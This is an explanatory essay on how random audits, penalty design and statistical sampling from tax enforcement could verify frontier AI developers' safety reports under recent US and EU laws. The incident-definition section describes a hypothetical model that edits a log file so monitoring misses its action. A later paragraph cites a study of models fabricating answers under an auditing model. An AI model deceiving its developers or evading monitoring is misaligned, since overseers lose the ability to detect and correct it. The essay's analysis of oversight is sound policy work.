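# Random Audits and Statistical Sampling in the Oversight of AI Developers: Lessons from Tax and Financial Enforcement

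## How regulators check what AI developers report about safety

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union and three American states now have laws that require these companies to describe in writing how they keep their models from causing a catastrophe, and to tell the authorities when something goes badly wrong. Regulators mostly have to trust that what the companies write is true.

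Tax agencies also rely on self-reports, and every year they pick some returns and compare them with the taxpayers' records. Financial auditors do much the same with company accounts. Both have decades of experience in deciding how many items to check, how to choose them and what to do about false ones. Some of that experience should carry over to AI, but some probably won't, because there are very few AI companies to check and "our safeguards are adequate" is a harder claim to test than "I earned $70,000".

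Governments rely on self-reports mainly because developers know much more than they do. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) calls this an "information deficit" and gives the example of early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which left out foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like chatbots. The speed of AI development is another reason. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

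*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's law, describes the arrangement as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies then verify what the companies claim. So far, the verification part is much less developed.

### What developers must report

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires three kinds of document from a large developer:

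- **A safety framework.** The company publishes its own protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. These have to cover the thresholds at which it treats a model's capabilities as dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the risks of using the model inside the company. The company reviews the framework at least once a year and has 30 days to publish and justify any material change.
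- **Risk assessments.** With each new model, the company publishes summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and says how far outside evaluators took part. It also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies.
- **Incident reports.** The company has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours.

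The statute defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. Most everyday complaints about AI, such as wrong or biased answers, fall outside this definition.

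New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, follows California's law closely, often word for word, but is stricter in places. A company has 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Its framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each risk. It also needs the state's agreement to send its internal-use summaries less often than every three months.

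Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It also takes effect on January 1, 2027, though some duties start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Its main requirements resemble those of the earlier laws: a public framework, regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk (Illinois Senate GOP, *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*, 2026). From 2028, each large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year, which neither of the other two states requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

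Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU's AI Act with the California and New York laws because all of them have developers assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them. Since August 2025 the Act has required the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" to evaluate the model, assess and reduce those risks, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act presumes systemic risk once training takes more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold, so it probably covers more companies.

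California's SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review each incident report that a developer files and, from 2027, to publish a yearly summary without company names. The law does not give the office the power to inspect the records behind a report. The public can't check much either, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public records requests, and companies may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the unredacted versions for five years, which would be useful to any future auditor.

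New York is still building its oversight capacity. Its new AI office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November, the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

### An incident that only the company can see

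California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same way, and the definition shows why checking from outside is hard. Three of its four parts involve harm that outsiders would probably notice eventually: someone tampers with or steals a model's weights and people get hurt, a developer loses control of a model and people get hurt, or one of the listed catastrophes happens. The fourth part requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke that behaviour, and "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

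Suppose a developer's staff use an unreleased model to write code. The model edits a log file, which causes the monitoring software to miss something the model did, and an engineer notices a week later. To determine whether the company must file a report, someone at the company has to decide whether the edit was deception or a clumsy attempt to tidy up, and then whether it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If they decide the incident doesn't have to be reported, the company files nothing, and the regulator can't tell this case from one in which the model behaved perfectly or nobody looked at the logs.

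An outsider can't rerun the episode, because the model isn't public. The log, the engineer's notes and staff messages about it are all on the company's own servers. New York's wording may help a little, because the 72-hour reporting period can start as soon as the company learns enough to support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. An auditor who found a worried message from the engineer would then have a date to work from, but finding it would require access to the company's records.

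Kolt and colleagues had suggested that developers report near misses as well as actual harm. Such a rule would depend less on the company's judgement, since an edited log might be reportable whether or not anyone thought it raised the risk of a catastrophe. The state laws mostly kept the category of reportable incidents small instead.

### How few companies the laws cover

The American laws apply in two tiers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large frontier developer" also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents and publish some basic facts about each model. The framework and risk summary requirements apply only to large frontier developers.

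None of these statutes specifies how many companies it covers. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) mentions OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and Meta almost certainly qualify too, and there may be a few more, but the total is unlikely to be much above ten. A better count should be available soon, because large developers must register with New York by January 1, 2027, and the state must then publish a list of those that have (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*).

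Even this list will rely partly on self-reporting, because outsiders can only estimate how much computing a company used to train a model. California's legislature seems to have recognized the problem, since it requires the state's Department of Technology to consider, when it reviews the definitions each year, whether outsiders could verify who falls under them.

### What an audit is

The terms used in the rest of the subject come from tax enforcement, and a simple tax return can explain them. A self-employed carpenter, for example, might earn $80,000 in a year, $10,000 of it in cash, and report $70,000.

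The return is a **self-report**, a statement that someone makes about themselves and that an authority relies on. In an **audit**, someone other than the author checks that statement against the underlying records. Here, a tax examiner would go through the carpenter's invoices, bank statements and receipts. Reading the return carefully and finding that the sums add up is not an audit in this sense, because the examiner has looked only at the return. For the same reason, an official who only reads a safety framework and finds it thorough has not audited it.

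The agency can choose whom to audit in two ways. In a **targeted audit**, it picks the carpenter because something suggests a problem, such as his buying far more timber than $70,000 of work would need. In a **random audit**, it picks him by chance, with a probability it knows in advance. The carpenter can hope to avoid a targeted audit by making his return look ordinary, but he can't change his chance of a random one.

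Four quantities then describe his situation (the figures are invented):

- The **audit probability**, *p*, is the chance that the agency audits a given return. Say it is 1 in 100.
- The **detection rate**, *d*, is the chance that an audit finds a false statement that is there. Cash leaves few traces, so say it is one half. The chance that the agency catches the carpenter this year is *p* × *d*, or 1 in 200.
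- The **gain**, *G*, is what he earns from the false statement. At a tax rate of 25 percent, hiding $10,000 saves him $2,500.
- The **penalty**, *F*, is everything he loses if the agency finds out, including the gain that it takes back. If he has to pay the $2,500 plus a fine of $2,000, *F* is $4,500.

People often forget about *d*, the probability that an audit detects a violation. An agency can audit every tax return and still miss hidden cash payments if its examiners don't know how to recognize them.

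All four have counterparts for an AI developer, though they are harder to quantify. The gain from a false safety report might be releasing a model to customers two months earlier than the company's own framework would have allowed. The penalty would include a fine and any business the company lost when the story came out. The detection rate is the chance that an auditor who has the logs, test results and internal messages would realise that the report was false.

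### How a safety report differs from a tax return

The most obvious difference from tax enforcement is the number of filers. The US Internal Revenue Service gets more than 150 million individual returns a year. The state AI laws will bring in reports from perhaps ten large companies, which is too few for an agency to audit a one percent sample.

Tax agencies also get information from third parties. An employer reports what it paid each worker, and a bank reports how much interest each customer earned, so a computer can check those figures against the return without an audit. No one reports the carpenter's cash, which is why he left it out. Similarly, no third party routinely reports almost any of the information in a safety report. There are some partial substitutes. A cloud provider knows roughly how much computing it sold to a developer, an outside evaluator has its own test results, and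 SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they go to the attorney general. But an employee has to decide to speak up and may be wrong about what they saw, whereas a bank has to report on every account every year.

Safety reports are also harder to check than tax returns because of the kind of statement they contain. An examiner with the right records can determine whether an income figure is correct, but the important sentences in a safety report tend to be judgements, such as that a model's capabilities fall below a dangerous threshold or that a safeguard is good enough. Two competent people can read the same test results and disagree. The California and New York laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they allow for such disagreement by exempting any statement that the company made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances.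 Showing that a company was wrong therefore does not by itself show that it broke the law.

This last difference is one of degree. Tax returns also contain judgements, such as how much of a van's mileage was for business, and safety reports also contain plain facts. Auditors can use records to establish whether the company ran a test it says it ran, which version of the model it tested, and when someone first noticed an incident. How useful an audit would be depends heavily on how much of a safety report consists of such facts.

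There are four main views on what AI oversight should borrow from tax and financial enforcement. The first is that audits should be rare and random, with penalties for false reports so large that lying isn't worth the risk even when an audit is unlikely. The second is that random audits are useful mainly for measurement, because a random sample, unlike a targeted one, can show how often reports in general are wrong. The third, which is closest to what Illinois has enacted, is that an auditor should visit every company every year to check a sample of its records, such as training runs and incident files. The fourth is that, because there are so few companies, supervisors should have year-round access to every large developer, much as bank examiners have at the biggest banks.

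## The case for rare random audits with large penalties

An audit takes an examiner's time, while a fine only transfers money. The economist Gary Becker built a theory of law enforcement on that difference in *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). The theory covers tax evasion as well as burglary, and it is the source of the case for rare audits with large penalties.

Becker assumed that people break a law when they expect to gain more from it than from spending their time and money on something else. An authority can deter them by catching more of them, which takes police, examiners and courts. It can also raise the fine, which costs almost nothing because the treasury gains whatever the offender loses. Risk-neutral offenders care only about the average outcome, so they would as soon lose $100 for certain as face a 1 in 10 chance of losing $1,000. If the authority halves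 their chance of being caught and doubles the fine, they will offend as often as before, and the authority will save money. It can repeat this step, so the cheapest policy for risk-neutral offenders is a chance of being caught close to zero and a fine large enough to make up for it.

A fine cannot exceed the offender's entire wealth, so Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in their survey *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, set the upper limit at that amount. If people are risk-neutral, any smaller fine is wasteful, because the authority could raise it, spend less on enforcement and deter just as many people.

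Their survey also counts an offender's gain as a gain to society. The right fine is then the harm divided by the probability of detection, so that people offend only when their gain exceeds the harm they do. That rule may suit a factory deciding whether to haul its waste away or pay for the pollution, but it suits false safety reports less well, since a regulator presumably wants to stop those altogether. To do that, the regulator has to set the penalty above the reporter's gain, regardless of how much harm the lie does.

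### When lying stops paying

An authority catches a liar with probability *p* × *d*. A liar who gets away with it keeps the gain, *G*. One who doesn't also bears the full penalty, *F*, and ends up with *G* − *F*. On average, lying is therefore worth

(1 − *pd*) × *G* + *pd* × (*G* − *F*) = *G* − *pdF*

Telling the truth earns nothing extra, so a risk-neutral reporter prefers it once *G* − *pdF* falls to zero or below. Rearranging gives the deterrence condition:

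*p* × *d* × *F* ≥ *G*

The carpenter gains $2,500 by lying, and his 1 in 200 risk of losing $4,500 costs him only $22.50 on average. To deter him at this audit rate, the agency would need a penalty of $500,000, which is probably more than he owns. More audits alone wouldn't deter him. Even if the agency audited him every year, it would find the cash only half the time, and his average loss of $2,250 would still be less than his gain.

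Suppose a false safety report lets a developer release a model two months earlier, and that this is worth $100 million (an invented figure). If the chance of an audit is 1 in 20 and an audit finds half of all false reports, the penalty has to reach $4 billion to offset the expected gain. If audits found 90 percent of them, about $2.2 billion would be enough. Better auditors can therefore substitute for larger fines, and may be easier to get.

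The gain from cheating also depends on the cost of complying honestly. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, describe a loan applicant who can either earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake an asset figure at a cost of 0.2, and who loses another 2 if the lender detects the fake. If the lender detects 5 percent of fakes, faking has an expected cost of 0.3, so the applicant fakes. If it detects 40 percent, the expected cost rises to 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. A developer faces a similar choice if it can either run a difficult safety test or falsely report that it did. Making the real test cheaper reduces *G* and therefore the penalty the regulator needs.

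The condition assumes risk neutrality, and Becker doubted that criminals are risk neutral. Judges had long held that certainty of punishment deters more than severity, and the estimates he cited for seven felonies suggested the same. In his model, this is true only of offenders who like risk. A tiny chance of a giant fine is no longer the best policy for such offenders, because the gamble itself attracts them. The extreme version of the proposal therefore fits badly with some of the earliest evidence, although that evidence concerned crimes such as burglary and robbery, and a company with a legal department may behave differently.

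### Why tax models predict too much cheating

In 1972 Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied this reasoning to income tax. They treated a taxpayer as an investor who divides income between a safe asset and a risky one. Declared income is the safe asset, because the tax on it is certain, and hidden income is the risky one. In their model, more audits and higher penalties both reduce evasion.

The effect of the tax rate was less clear. Allingham and Sandmo had set the penalty as a share of the income hidden. When the tax rate rises, hiding a dollar saves more while the penalty stays the same, which encourages evasion. But the higher tax leaves people poorer, and poorer people may be less willing to gamble. Shlomo Yitzhaki pointed out in 1974 that many tax laws set the penalty as a share of the *tax* evaded. The gain and the penalty then rise together, so only the effect of being poorer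 remains. If people take fewer risks when they have less money, the model implies that higher taxes reduce evasion, which many economists find hard to believe.

Yitzhaki's correction matters for the design of penalties more generally. If the authority takes back the gain and adds a fine of *θ* times the gain, *F* equals (1 + *θ*) × *G*. *G* then cancels out of the deterrence condition, which becomes

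*p* × *d* × (1 + *θ*) ≥ 1

The same rule deters both small and large lies, whereas a fine with a fixed dollar cap deters less as the value of an early release grows.

The trouble is that rare audits deter evasion only if *θ* is very large. Suppose the agency audits 1 percent of returns, its audits always find the truth, and it charges evaders the tax they owe plus a 20 percent penalty. A taxpayer with $80,000 of income and a tax rate of 25 percent should pay $20,000. If he declares nothing, he has a 99 percent chance of saving $20,000 and a 1 percent chance of losing an extra $4,000, so he gains $19,760 on average. At this audit rate, the fine would have to be 99 times the evaded tax to deter him.

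Risk aversion is too weak to explain why people turn this bet down. Economists measure it with a coefficient that is zero for a risk-neutral person and higher for more cautious people. With these numbers, anyone with a coefficient below about 17 would do best to hide every dollar. Most estimates for real people are well below 10, yet Americans pay roughly 85 percent of the tax they owe.

Taxpayers comply partly because, for most income, the chance of being caught is higher than the 1 percent audit rate, since employers and banks report that income too. Some people also don't want to cheat. How much the audits themselves add has to be measured. Either way, a regulator shouldn't rely on the honesty of ordinary taxpayers when it sets penalties for AI developers, whose reports are more like the carpenter's cash than like a salary.

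### Designing audits when the auditor can keep its word

An agency reads a report before deciding whether to audit, so it can announce in advance that some kinds of report are more likely to lead to an audit, unlike in the condition so far, where every report is treated alike. Economists have worked out the best announcement under the important assumption of commitment, meaning that the agency will do what it announced.

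Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) studied a firm whose investors can't see its earnings unless someone pays to verify them. If each type of claim must be either always verified or never verified, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The firm pays a fixed sum when it can, and every claim that it can't leads to an expensive examination. But Townsend also showed that examining only some of these claims, at random, can leave both sides better off.

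A small tax example (with invented numbers) shows why. A trader earns either $40,000 or $100,000 a year and owes $6,000 in tax on the lower income or $30,000 on the higher. The agency can take everything from a trader it catches lying. In a good year, an honest trader keeps $70,000, while one who falsely reports a bad year keeps $94,000 if not audited and nothing if audited. Auditing every report of a bad year would deter lying, but auditing about 26 percent of them is enough, since a 74 percent chance of keeping $94,000 is worth slightly less than a certain $70,000. The agency never has to audit a report of a good year, because nobody gains by overstating their income.

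Border and Sobel (1987) found in *Samurai Accountant* that the agency can do better still by rewarding people whose audits show they were honest. In the example, the agency could charge $7,895 on reports of a bad year and refund all of it whenever an audit confirms the report. An audit rate of 24 percent is then enough. The honest trader still pays $6,000 on average, while the liar pays more because he never qualifies for the refund.

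The saving is small here, but the reasoning is general. Border and Sobel assumed risk-neutral taxpayers and error-free audits. In 1989, Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png extended the analysis to risk-averse taxpayers. They found that, under very general conditions, the agency should audit some reports at random and reward those it finds to be truthful.

Border and Sobel capped the rewards in their model. Without a cap, the agency would promise an enormous reward with a minute probability, the counterpart of Becker's huge but rare fine, and nobody would believe the promise. They also capped penalties at the agent's wealth, noting that the American constitution forbids the government to torture tax evaders.

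For an AI company, the equivalent of reporting a bad year is filing a report that saves it trouble, such as a statement that a model falls below the danger threshold or that there were no incidents this quarter. Under this theory, the regulator should audit those reports. It has less reason to check a company that reports a serious incident against its own interest. The reward for passing an audit could be a refund of fees, or perhaps fewer filings the following year.

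These models have one agent, or many who don't affect one another. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) considers an agency that faces a population of applicants and wants to protect itself against the worst way they might all behave. Its main example is an American benefit for people with less than $2,000 in assets, where the agency can check only a fraction of claims.

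In one of their numerical examples, an applicant receives 1 for a truthful low claim and 2 for a high claim, and the penalty for a false high claim is 4. If the agency audits exactly a quarter of high claims, a false one is worth 2 − ¼ × 4 = 1 on average, the same as the truth. The model assumes that indifferent applicants do whatever is worst for the agency, so they lie. Any rate even slightly above a quarter makes them honest, but a rate closer to a quarter always requires fewer audits, so there is no single best rate. Das and colleagues provide an algorithm that gets as close to the ideal as the agency likes.

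They also found that, under their assumptions, the agency gains nothing by waiting to see the whole batch of reports before setting its audit rates. A regulator could then publish its rates in advance and leave them unchanged. But the result relies on a population so large that no single report changes the overall pattern. With ten developers, each company's report is a tenth of the batch, so the result probably doesn't apply.

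### When the auditor can't commit

If an audit plan works, everyone tells the truth, so the agency already knows what each audit will find and has less reason to do it. Each audit also costs money and, in Border and Sobel's scheme, ends in a refund, so an agency with a tight budget will be tempted to announce audits and then not do them. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, adds that random plans are especially hard to enforce, because an outsider can hardly tell whether an agency that audited nobody this year broke its promise or happened to select nobody.

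One remedy for a government that can't bind itself is to delegate the audits. In *Delegation as Commitment* (Mookherjee 1989), the government appoints a manager to run them and pays the manager according to publicly visible totals. This achieves everything that full commitment would. The government does worse if it keeps control and commits directly to the same totals.

To see what happens without any remedy, economists use the inspection game. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, give the standard solution, which is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose a company gains $10 million from a false report and loses $40 million if the agency finds out. An audit costs the agency $1 million and always finds a lie, and catching one is worth $10 million to the agency. In millions of dollars, the results are:

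| | Agency audits | Agency doesn't audit |
|---|---|---|
| Company lies | Company −30, agency +9 | Company +10, agency 0 |
| Company tells the truth | Company 0, agency −1 | Company 0, agency 0 |

No fixed pair of choices lasts. If the agency always audits, the company tells the truth. The agency is then wasting its money and stops, at which point the company starts lying and the agency has a reason to audit again. The only stable outcome is for both to be unpredictable, each at a rate that leaves the other with no preference:

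- The agency is indifferent when an audit brings in as much as it costs. If the company lies with probability *x*, that means 10*x* = 1, so the company lies 10 percent of the time.
- The company is indifferent when the average penalty equals the gain. If the agency audits with probability *y*, that means 40*y* = 10, so the agency audits 25 percent of the time.

If the penalty doubles to $80 million, the company's calculation becomes 80*y* = 10, and the audit rate falls to 12.5 percent. The larger fine lets the agency audit less often, but the company still lies 10 percent of the time because the agency's calculation doesn't include the company's penalty.

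This paradox of the inspection game is a serious problem for the policy of rare audits and large fines. The size of the fine affects how often the company lies only if the agency can commit to an audit rate. With that commitment, the agency in the example could promise to audit slightly more than 12.5 percent of reports after the fine doubled, and the company would never lie.

Anything that makes auditing more attractive to the agency does reduce lying in the game. If an audit cost $500,000, the company would lie 5 percent of the time. If audits found only half of all lies, that would rise to 20 percent. A legislature that doubts its regulator will audit might therefore do more good by paying for the audits, or by requiring a fixed number of them, than by raising the maximum fine.

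Real people don't play the game quite as the theory predicts. The sociologist Heiko Rauhut, whose version of the game Ishikawa and Fontanari use, tested it in the laboratory in the late 2000s. Heavier punishment made his subjects inspect less, as predicted, but it also made them steal less, contrary to the theory. People probably react to the size of the punishment without fully thinking through how the inspectors will respond to it. A large company with good lawyers might reason further ahead than a student in an experiment.

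Ishikawa and Fontanari reach a similar result without assuming that players calculate. Their simulated citizens and inspectors meet at random and sometimes copy a peer who did better. In an infinitely large population, crime and inspection rates cycle around those that the standard solution predicts. In a finite population, chance eventually pushes the cycle to a point where either everyone offends or nobody does. High penalties make it much more likely that crime dies out. Oddly, penalties barely above the gain from crime also work well, and medium-sized ones work worst.

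It's not clear that this restores the case for large fines for AI developers. In the simulations too, the penalty stops mattering when inspectors are very scarce compared with citizens, and the outcome depends on how common crime was at the start. A more basic problem is that the model describes large groups whose members copy one another's successes, which a handful of developers and one state office don't much resemble.

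The same problem has turned up in the training of AI models. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes training one model to solve programming problems and another to audit its answers. In the paper's equations, as in the inspection game, the rate of good behaviour depends only on the auditor's payoffs, and a harsher penalty for the solver mostly leads to fewer audits. The paper introduces an algorithm that keeps adjusting both models' rewards as they learn, which cut fabricated answers on programming tests by up to 52 percent. A third party with the power to change both players' payoffs can therefore escape the paradox. For AI developers and their regulator, that party would have to be the legislature, which would adjust the payoffs much more slowly than a training algorithm does.

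### Lower penalties for those who report themselves

Much of what the AI laws require is for companies to tell the authorities when something goes wrong. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) argued in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that the penalty for someone who comes forward should equal, or be slightly less than, the average penalty they would face by keeping quiet.

Suppose a company that hides an incident has a 10 percent chance of being caught and losing $50 million. Hiding the incident therefore costs it $5 million on average. If the penalty for a self-reported incident is just under $5 million, the company will report. Its incentive to prevent incidents barely changes, because an incident still costs it about $5 million.

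Self-reporting benefits the authority because it no longer has to investigate the companies that come forward. If 20 out of 100 companies report an incident, auditing 10 percent of the rest takes 8 audits instead of 10. Companies that dislike risk also benefit, since they face a known penalty instead of an uncertain one. Kaplow and Shavell showed that for any enforcement system without self-reporting, there is a cheaper one with self-reporting that deters equally well. They also found that some enforcement is always worth its cost when companies can self-report, however expensive each examination is, which isn't true without self-reporting.

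With only ten or so developers to oversee, an AI regulator would save few audits through self-reporting. The main benefit would be learning about incidents it would otherwise never hear of.

The discount also has to make up for everything the company loses by reporting, and the official penalty may be the smallest part of that. If silence would cost a company $5 million on average, but reporting the incident would drive away customers worth more than that, the company will keep quiet even if the law imposes no penalty on those who report. This is an argument for keeping incident reports confidential, as California's law does, because confidentiality limits the business a company loses by reporting. It would otherwise seem only to hurt the public. But confidentiality also makes the threat of an audit more important, because no outsider will notice what a report left out.

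### Why the largest fine is not always best

The proof that fines should be as large as possible assumes that people are risk neutral. Polinsky and Shavell (1979) showed in *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines* that the conclusion can fail when people dislike risk. Their later survey explains why. To a cautious person, a 1 percent chance of losing $10,000 is worse than a 10 percent chance of losing $1,000. An authority that moves from the smaller fine to the larger one can therefore cut its detection rate by more than a factor of ten and still deter equally well. But it then collects less in fines on average, and taxpayers have to make up the difference. The people who still offend are no better off, because the added risk offsets the lower average fine. If they are cautious enough, the lost revenue exceeds what the authority saves on enforcement.

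The objection from risk aversion is likely to be weaker for large companies than for individuals, though it still applies. Diversified shareholders should be close to risk neutral about any one AI company's fine, but the executives who sign the reports have their careers at stake and are probably more cautious.

The objection that large fines expose people to risk is weaker still if the law punishes only those at fault. In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, people who can avoid all punishment by meeting a clear standard will meet it, so they bear no risk and the largest fine is best. The good-faith exemption in the California and New York laws works roughly like this. A company that qualifies for it bears no risk from a very large penalty, provided that auditors and courts never make mistakes.

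Auditors will make some mistakes, especially about the judgements in a safety report. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti added false accusations to their model and found that the mix of detection and penalty then matters a great deal to society, even though a would-be cheat cares only about the product of the two. An enforcer that doesn't bear the harm of accusing honest people prefers severe penalties and little checking, while one that takes the harm into account prefers more checking and milder penalties. But every check can go wrong, so in their model the best amount of checking is just enough to deter cheating.

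Very large penalties can also make detection harder. Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when they think a punishment is too harsh. Polinsky and Shavell add that offenders may try harder to avoid discovery. In an AI company, this could mean discussing incidents by phone instead of in writing, or not running a test whose result might look bad later. If doubling *F* leads companies to keep so few records that *d* falls by half, the expected penalty is unchanged and the regulator has less to examine in each audit.

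## The case for random audits as a way to measure compliance

A regulator that knows *p*, *d*, *F* and *G* can work out whether a developer can expect to gain by lying, but not how many reports are false, because people don't always act on their incentives and some make honest mistakes. Supporters of using random audits for measurement argue that only random audits can supply this number. Any cheating the audits also deter is an added benefit.

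Suppose an agency receives 10,000 tax returns, audits the 100 that look most suspicious and finds that 80 are false. It has learned almost nothing about the other 9,900. If it instead audits 100 returns chosen at random and finds 12 false ones, it can estimate that about 12 percent of all returns are false. The margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the total is probably between 600 and 1,800. Even at the low end, the targeted audits would have missed about 500 false returns.

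Targeted audits can also mislead an agency about where to look. If examiners suspect restaurants, they audit restaurants and find unpaid tax there, which makes them more suspicious of restaurants. Dentists may have found a new way to hide income, but the agency won't notice because it rarely audits them.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long used random audits to improve its targeted ones. It builds formulas from the random results and uses them to score other returns for likely errors. GAO's *New Compliance Research Effort Is on Track, but Important Work Remains* (2002), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, shows how much the formulas helped. In the year before the IRS first used them, on 1968 returns, 46 percent of its audits ended with no change to the tax owed, so they took up honest people's time and brought in no money. For returns filed in 1994, the share was about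 19 percent. But the IRS had last updated the formulas with data from 1988, and as they aged the share rose to 24 percent for 1998 returns.

### From line-by-line audits to the National Research Program

The 1988 data came from the Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program, in which examiners asked a random sample of people to prove every line of their tax returns. The IRS ran these studies about every three years, and the last one covered about 50,000 individual returns.

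For 1994 returns, the IRS planned a much larger study of more than 150,000 returns, 92,000 of them from individuals and the rest from corporations and partnerships. Taxpayers, Congress and the press objected to the burden on people who had done nothing wrong, and the IRS cancelled the study before the audits began. According to Bennett, an IRS researcher, in *Preliminary Results of the National Research Program's Reporting Compliance Study*, the agency tried three times in the 1990s to run such a study and failed each time to win enough support.

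In 2000 the IRS set up a replacement, the National Research Program, which was meant to be less intrusive. Staff first gathered what the agency could find without contacting the taxpayer, such as earlier returns, reports from employers and banks, and property records. An examiner then marked the lines this material couldn't confirm, and the audit concentrated on those. GAO reported that the IRS expected to accept about 8,000 of some 49,000 returns with no contact, and to settle another 9,000 by letter.

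The IRS audited more returns in person than it had forecast. Of the 46,007 returns in the first study, which covered 2001, it accepted fewer than 3,000 without an audit and sent 41,067, or 89 percent, for in-person audits. GAO's *IRS Is Implementing the National Research Program as Planned* (2003) attributed this partly to the age of the 1988 data behind the forecast and partly to a change in the rules for sorting returns. AI regulators should probably expect even less from desk checks like these, because they get so little information from third parties.

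The IRS also gave 1,683 of the returns a full line-by-line audit to check whether the lighter audits missed noncompliance. The lighter audits seemed to find more noncompliance, by slightly over two percentage points. Bennett called this counterintuitive and suspected that the comparison sample was too small or wrongly weighted. The IRS treated the two methods as equivalent until someone could explain the difference.

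The main result was that people had reported 92.4 percent of the tax that examiners thought they owed, compared with 93.2 percent in 1988. The figure had been between 91.6 and 93.2 percent in every study since 1979, so compliance had hardly changed in two decades. Compliance looks much worse when measured by returns instead of dollars. Nearly 40 percent of returns understated the balance due and another 8 percent overstated it, although many of these errors were under $100. An AI regulator would face the same choice of measure, because it might find that half of all safety reports contain an error but that very few of the errors matter.

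These figures cover only what examiners detected, and they include both mistakes and lies. Examiners did record a reason for each error, choosing from 46 codes that included arithmetic slips, bad advice from a tax preparer and intentional misrepresentation. A similar list would be useful for AI audits, because a regulator would respond differently to careless record-keeping than to deceit.

The IRS later reduced its samples from about 46,000 returns for 2001 to roughly 15,000 a year, and then to 4,000 each for 2017 and 2019.

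### How the IRS picks a return

The best public description of how the sample is drawn is *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022), from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which oversees the IRS.

A random draw doesn't have to give everyone the same chance. The IRS sorts individual returns into 88 groups, or strata, according to features such as income and whether the person runs a business. It then decides how many returns it wants from each stratum and divides by the number it expects to receive. For 2017, three of the strata looked like this:

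| Stratum | Returns expected | Returns wanted | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest chance | 65,617,400 | 1,118 | 1 in 58,692 |
| Middling chance | 646,937 | 134 | 1 in 4,828 |
| Highest chance | 46,630 | 337 | 1 in 138 |

The IRS samples people with high incomes at a higher rate because there are few of them and it particularly wants to know how well they comply. If every return had the same chance of selection, a sample of about 11,000 would include only three or four from the highest-income stratum.

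The draw itself has four steps:

1. Before the filing season, IRS statisticians fix the strata, the selection rates and a seed, the number that starts a random-number generator.
2. A contractor enters the seed into statistical software, which produces a list of 200 million numbers between 0 and 1. The same seed always produces the same list.
3. Each week, a computer program puts the new returns in order of taxpayer identification number and gives each one the next number on the list.
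4. The program selects a return if its number is no higher than the selection rate for its stratum.

In TIGTA's example, the tenth return in the first week belongs to the 1-in-138 stratum, where the rate is about 0.0072. The tenth number on the list is 0.00085, which is below that rate, so the program selects the return. If the same return had belonged to the stratum with the lowest rate, about 0.000017, the program would not have selected it.

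### From a sample to the tax gap

When the IRS averages its audit results, it has to weight each audited return by the number of returns it represents, because the strata are sampled at such different rates. That number is about 58,692 in the first stratum in the table and 138 in the last.

Suppose audits find an average of $200 in unreported tax in the first stratum and $40,000 in the last (invented figures). A plain average over the 1,455 audits comes to about $9,400 per return, because the sample overrepresents rich people. Multiplying each stratum's average by its number of returns gives $13.1 billion for the first and $1.9 billion for the last. The total of $15 billion, divided by all 65.7 million returns, is only about $228 per return.

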